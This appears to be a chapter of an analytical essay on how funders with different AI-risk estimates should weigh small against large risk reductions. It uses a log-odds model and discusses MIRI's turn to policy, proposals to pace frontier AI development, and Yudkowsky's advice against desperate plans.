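Contests create stronger incentives. The Future Fund offered its largest prizes for arguments that would move its estimate to an extreme, and Beckstead acknowledged that this might encourage people to hold views unlike the fund's. He thought this was hard to avoid when seeking information that would change decisions. People who shared the fund's views could compete for a separate $200,000 prize for the best reference work on a question. A panel of forecasters with strong track records could also recommend prizes that the fund had declined to award, in case entrants doubted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake.

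Open Philanthropy kept its judges anonymous so that entrants could not aim at any one person's beliefs. A critic commenting on the announcement warned that a panel drawn entirely from one organisation would probably confirm what its members already thought. An organiser replied that the aim was to change the organisation's own thinking, which outsiders would find harder to judge. Both concerns also apply to ordinary grant applications, since applicants can often read what a funder has published about AI risk and adjust their estimates to match. Applicants can less easily tailor their account of what the project would change and how the funder could tell if it failed, and that account is more useful for estimating β.

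## Should a pessimistic funder back small improvements or very large ones?

A funder who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 99% will turn down most projects that remove one bit, because each lowers the risk by only about a percentage point. The same funder may still have good reason to pay for a programme that removes seven bits. A small change lowers the risk most when the risk starts at 50%, and the larger the change, the higher the starting risk at which it helps most.

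### The square-root rule

Suppose a programme divides the odds of catastrophe by k. If it started from a slightly higher risk, it would gain a thin slice at the top of the range it covers and lose one at the bottom. That is an improvement as long as the curve is steeper at the top. The programme therefore achieves most when the curve is equally steep at both ends, which happens when the starting and final risks are mirror images around 50%. If the starting odds are x to 1, the final odds must be 1 to x. So x/k = 1/x, and

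x = √k

From there, the risk falls by (√k − 1)/(√k + 1). The table gives the fall in percentage points.

| Odds divided by | Best starting risk | Fall from there | Fall from 50% | Fall from 99% | Fall from 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 17.2 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 76% | 51.9 | 40.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 91% | 81.8 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 93.9 | 49.9 | 90.0 | 49.9 |

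A hundredfold cut in the odds gains about 49 points from either 99% or 50%, and 82 points from 91%. Someone at 99% and someone at 50% should therefore pay the same for it, although they disagree by a factor of seventeen about the value of a one-bit project. For more extreme pessimists, even a hundredfold cut is too small. (In Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue, where the odds against the drone company were a million to one, a thousandfold improvement would have raised its chance of success only to 0.1%.)

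### Why early work looks useless

Above 50%, each bit lowers the risk by more than the one before. From 99%, a tenfold cut in the odds lowers the risk by 8 points, to 91%, and another lowers it by 41 points, to 50%.

If the risk starts at 99% and seven projects each remove one bit, they lower it by 1.0, 1.9, 3.6, 6.4, 10.5, 14.8 and 17.1 points in turn, to 44%. A funder who assessed each project separately against the 99% figure would credit each with one point and expect the whole programme to lower the risk by seven points, when it would actually lower it by 55.

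Such a funder might also close the programme after two or three projects because p had barely changed. A fairer test would be whether each project removed as many bits as its staff had promised. Funders need some test like this, because the staff of a failing programme can always say that the large gains will come later.

Increasing returns also give funders a reason to coordinate. Suppose two funders put the risk at 99%, each can pay for one project that cuts the odds of catastrophe tenfold, and each has a better use for the money unless its project lowers the risk by at least 15 points. Either project alone lowers the risk by 8 points, which is too little to justify it. Together they lower it by 49, more than the 30 needed to justify both. Each funder should pay if it is confident that the other will, and a funder who is unsure should pay if it thinks the chance that the other will pay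 is at least 21%. They could remove the doubt by each pledging to pay only if the other does.

If the risk started at 50%, the same two funders would have the opposite problem. The first tenfold cut in the odds of catastrophe would lower the risk by 41 percentage points and the second by only 8 more, so each funder might wait for the other to pay.

Each pessimistic funder can correctly claim that their grant made a difference of 41 points, given the other's grant. They can't add the two figures, because the whole programme gains only 49 points. The funders also need to be sure that their 99% estimate doesn't already include the programme's effect.

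If the money runs out after the first tenfold cut, the funders will have spent half the budget for a sixth of the benefit. A pessimist should therefore ask who will pay for the later stages of a large programme before funding the first.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's leaders are among the best-known pessimists about AI, and they have changed strategy to pursue a very large improvement. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, chief executive Malo Bourgon (2024) explains why the institute now puts policy and communication ahead of technical research. It wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them from reckless actors.

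MIRI had reversed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They dropped that idea and turned to alignment around 2003. In 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI's leaders spent the next two years looking for better plans.

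Bourgon gives two reasons for the latest change. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-viewed page for a week. At a US Senate forum in 2023, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) gives the same two reasons and says the halt would have to last long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward.

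Both reasons are about tractability and would make sense on almost any curve. MIRI's leaders came to think research had a lower β than they had hoped, and political work had a higher one. Bourgon still considers policy "very unlikely to save us", but he thinks every other plan he knows of is less likely to work.

Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, writes that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. If she is right, a partial slowdown would be worth nothing, whereas on the log-odds curve it would be worth something, though perhaps very little if the risk starts at 99%. MIRI's fallback is to build the legal and technical means to shut AI development down later, if governments decide that they must.

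In a footnote to Bourgon's update, a colleague at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. The colleague expected more from persuading AI companies and setting safety standards than from hoping for major regulation within three years. One reader called the change a net negative, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical research.

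Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a representative told potential donors that MIRI's next projects would be unlike anything it had tried, so its record, apart from a recent book and the publicity around it, offered little help in judging them. Attempts at very large shifts commonly have few precedents, so a funder has to guess at β.

### More researchers and more time

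The 2026 essay that compared person-years in AI safety and rocketry calls for a different kind of large programme, in which the safety field would more than double its growth rate and, if possible, gain more time before superhuman AI arrives. The field has been growing by about 20% a year. If alignment is 10% complete now, that rate would bring it to about 25% in five years, when the author thinks human-level AI might arrive. Growth of 50% a year would bring it to about 40%.

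On the same figures, faster growth and extra time achieve far more together than separately. Growth of 20% a year with two and a half extra years would also complete about 40% of the work. Growth of 50% a year with the same extra time would finish it. A funder who separately assessed a training scheme for new researchers and a campaign to slow AI development could reasonably reject both, and miss a combination that would work.

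The author thinks the faster growth is possible because plenty of people want to join the field. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose from 460 in summer 2023 to over 1,220 a year later. The author also suggests that reaching 40% might persuade the world to allow more time. In that case, a calculation based only on the final safety of AI would miss some of the value of half-finished research.

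### Proposals to slow the frontier

Slowing AI development is an obvious candidate for a large shift because it affects every dangerous project at once. In Gan's model of competing labs, a universal slowdown removed 6.1 bits, which would take a 99% risk down to 59% if every lab obeyed the rule.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, rather than an immediate slowdown, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

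In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

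In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

The log-odds curve explains part of the disagreement between Amodei and MIRI. If the risk is 20%, which is within Amodei's published range, halving the odds (removing one bit) lowers it by 9 percentage points, and cutting the odds a hundredfold lowers it by 20. The hundredfold cut reduces the risk only about twice as much, so it is hard to justify if it means giving up most of AI's benefits for decades. If the risk is 99%, the hundredfold cut reduces it about fifty times as much as halving the odds does.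 But Amodei and MIRI also disagree about whether a halt is possible and whether companies can make advanced AI safe without one, and neither dispute depends on the curve.

The voluntary steps so far are much smaller. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. A six-week delay is about a tenth of the shortest delay Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, and this one slows only one company.

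On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

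Gaps in the proposal matter a great deal to a pessimist. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. On that view, restraint by most companies delays catastrophe for a while, but the large shift requires all of them to hold back.

### Can large shifts justify their cost?

If the probability of catastrophe is 99%, cutting the odds a hundredfold is worth about fifty times as much as halving them (a one-bit cut), although it removes only 6.6 bits. A pessimistic funder can therefore pay over seven times as much per bit for the larger cut. At 50%, the larger cut is worth only about three times as much as the one-bit cut, so a funder should pay less than half as much per bit for it.

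Even the pessimist's allowance may be too small to cover the large programme. In the ratio form of the contest model, with m equal to 1, the small programme's one-bit reduction requires doubling safety effort, and the large programme's hundredfold cut in the odds requires multiplying it by a hundred. The large programme therefore needs 99 times as much extra effort for fifty times the benefit, so the small one achieves more per unit of effort. If extra effort is more decisive, with m equal to 2, the hundredfold cut requires only ten times the original effort. The large programme then needs about 22 times as much extra effort as the small one, so it achieves more per unit of effort.

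Increasing returns per bit therefore don't guarantee increasing returns per dollar. Political work might be an exception, because a treaty doesn't have to cost a hundred times as much as a research programme. The main drawback of political work for a funder may be its high chance of failure.

The argument for large programmes also assumes that the risk is about the same in every world. The earlier pessimist, whose headline estimate is 90%, gives 80% probability to doomed worlds and 20% to worlds at even odds. Removing one bit of risk where possible lowers that estimate by 3.3 points, and cutting the odds a hundredfold lowers it by 9.8. For someone who puts the risk at 90% in every world, the reductions would be 8 and 82 points. The pessimist should therefore weigh small projects against large ones as someone at 50% would, since only the worlds at even odds can improve.

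The answer depends on exactly how high the risk is in the bad worlds. If it is 99.9% instead of 100%, those worlds add less than 0.1 percentage points to the benefit of a one-bit project but about 7 points to the benefit of a hundredfold cut in the odds. Few people can tell whether they believe 99.9% or 100%, so a pessimist's case for a very large programme may depend on a distinction they can't make. There may also be worlds where research can't prevent catastrophe but a campaign to halt AI development still has a fair chance.

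### Large mistakes

Large efforts can also do great harm. For example, a halt that only careful companies observed might hand the lead to careless ones. As with the earlier gamble between halving and doubling the odds, a pessimist gains on average and an optimist loses, but the optimist's loss can be very large. If a policy is equally likely to cut the odds tenfold or raise them tenfold, the average risk falls by 3.6 percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 99% and rises by 17 points for someone who puts it at 10%.

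The pessimist should hesitate before adopting such a policy, because the optimist may be right. If the true risk is either 10% or 99%, the policy does more harm than good on average when the chance that it is 10% exceeds 18%. Someone who gives both views equal weight has an overall estimate of about 55% and should firmly reject the policy. So a pessimist has to be very sure of the high estimate before it can justify a dangerous gamble. Other people would also bear the consequences, and most of them have lower estimates.

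### Yudkowsky's advice against desperate plans

On the log-odds curve, a plan that rarely works can still look attractive when catastrophe is very likely. For example, a project that is certain to remove one bit and a long shot with a 10% chance of removing ten bits, and otherwise no effect, both remove one bit on average. If the risk starts at 99%, the sure project lowers it by one percentage point, while the long shot lowers it by an average of nine. If the risk starts at 50%, the reductions are 17 and five points.

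In his April Fools' Day 2022 essay, Yudkowsky nevertheless advised pessimists not to gamble on desperate plans. He thought people would find it hard to stay motivated by doubling a near-zero chance of survival, so he suggested aiming to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the log-odds of survival.

A plan that raises the overall probability of survival also raises its log-odds, so both measures rank plans in the same order and log-odds don't count against long shots. In the example, the long shot improves the overall odds elevenfold, or by about 3.5 bits. Long shots lose their advantage only if someone averages the bits across outcomes, and an earlier example showed that this can favour the worse plan.

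Yudkowsky's case depends instead on how such plans turn out. He thinks that if a plan in a complicated, untested field seems 40% likely to work, its real chance is nil. Even a plan that looked certain to him would have perhaps a 50% chance. He compares alignment to rocketry, where a fundamental mistake usually makes the rocket explode earlier than expected and hardly ever makes it fly better. In the example, the long shot beats the sure project if its real chance of success is above 1.1%. His advice therefore requires discounting the plan's apparent chance of success very heavily. That is plausible for a plan whose supporters answer every objection by saying humanity is doomed anyway, but less so for a proposal that has survived serious criticism.

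Yudkowsky's warning that desperate plans often do harm is weaker if the risk really is 99%, because a failed plan can then lower the chance of survival by at most one percentage point. The warning is much stronger if the risk might be lower. His argument for honesty applies in either case. He says that if people who care about the danger lie to win support, nobody will be able to trust them or cooperate with them when an unexpected opportunity appears. He also refuses to break ethical rules for a plan that will fail anyway.

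One participant in the discussion wanted more research that would probably fail but, if it succeeded, would help a great deal in the most likely version of the future. This standard allows ambitious plans but excludes those that work only if the problem turns out to be easier than the evidence suggests. On this reading, MIRI's campaign for a halt is consistent with Yudkowsky's advice, because MIRI's leaders expect the campaign to fail but don't pretend that alignment is easy or that governments already agree.

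Readers disagreed about whether "dignity" would motivate anyone. The reply *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts log-odds as the goal but calls the phrase demotivating and depressing. Another reader said the essay had persuaded them to work on alignment because it showed that nobody else had the problem under control. A third pointed out that newcomers who don't give great weight to future generations may see little reason to sacrifice a career to raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%.

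### Steady work at moderate estimates

People with moderate estimates have a simpler choice. At a risk of 20%, one bit of ordinary safety work removes 9 of the 20 percentage points of risk, and the next removes 5. The early work is therefore worthwhile even if later work fails or the money runs out. A certain bit is also worth far more to them than a long shot that averages one bit, since even ten bits would remove only about twice as much risk as one.

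These projects can also help a pessimist's larger plans. If four bits of ordinary work that the pessimist had not expected cut a 99% risk to 86%, the next bit lowers the risk by 10 percentage points instead of one. The pessimist can leave that work to funders with moderate estimates, who already have reason to pay for it, and look for a larger project that would add to it. This works only if the two kinds of project don't undermine each other. A campaign that persuaded researchers that alignment was hopeless, as MIRI's critic feared, would prevent the steady gains that a later large success might need.
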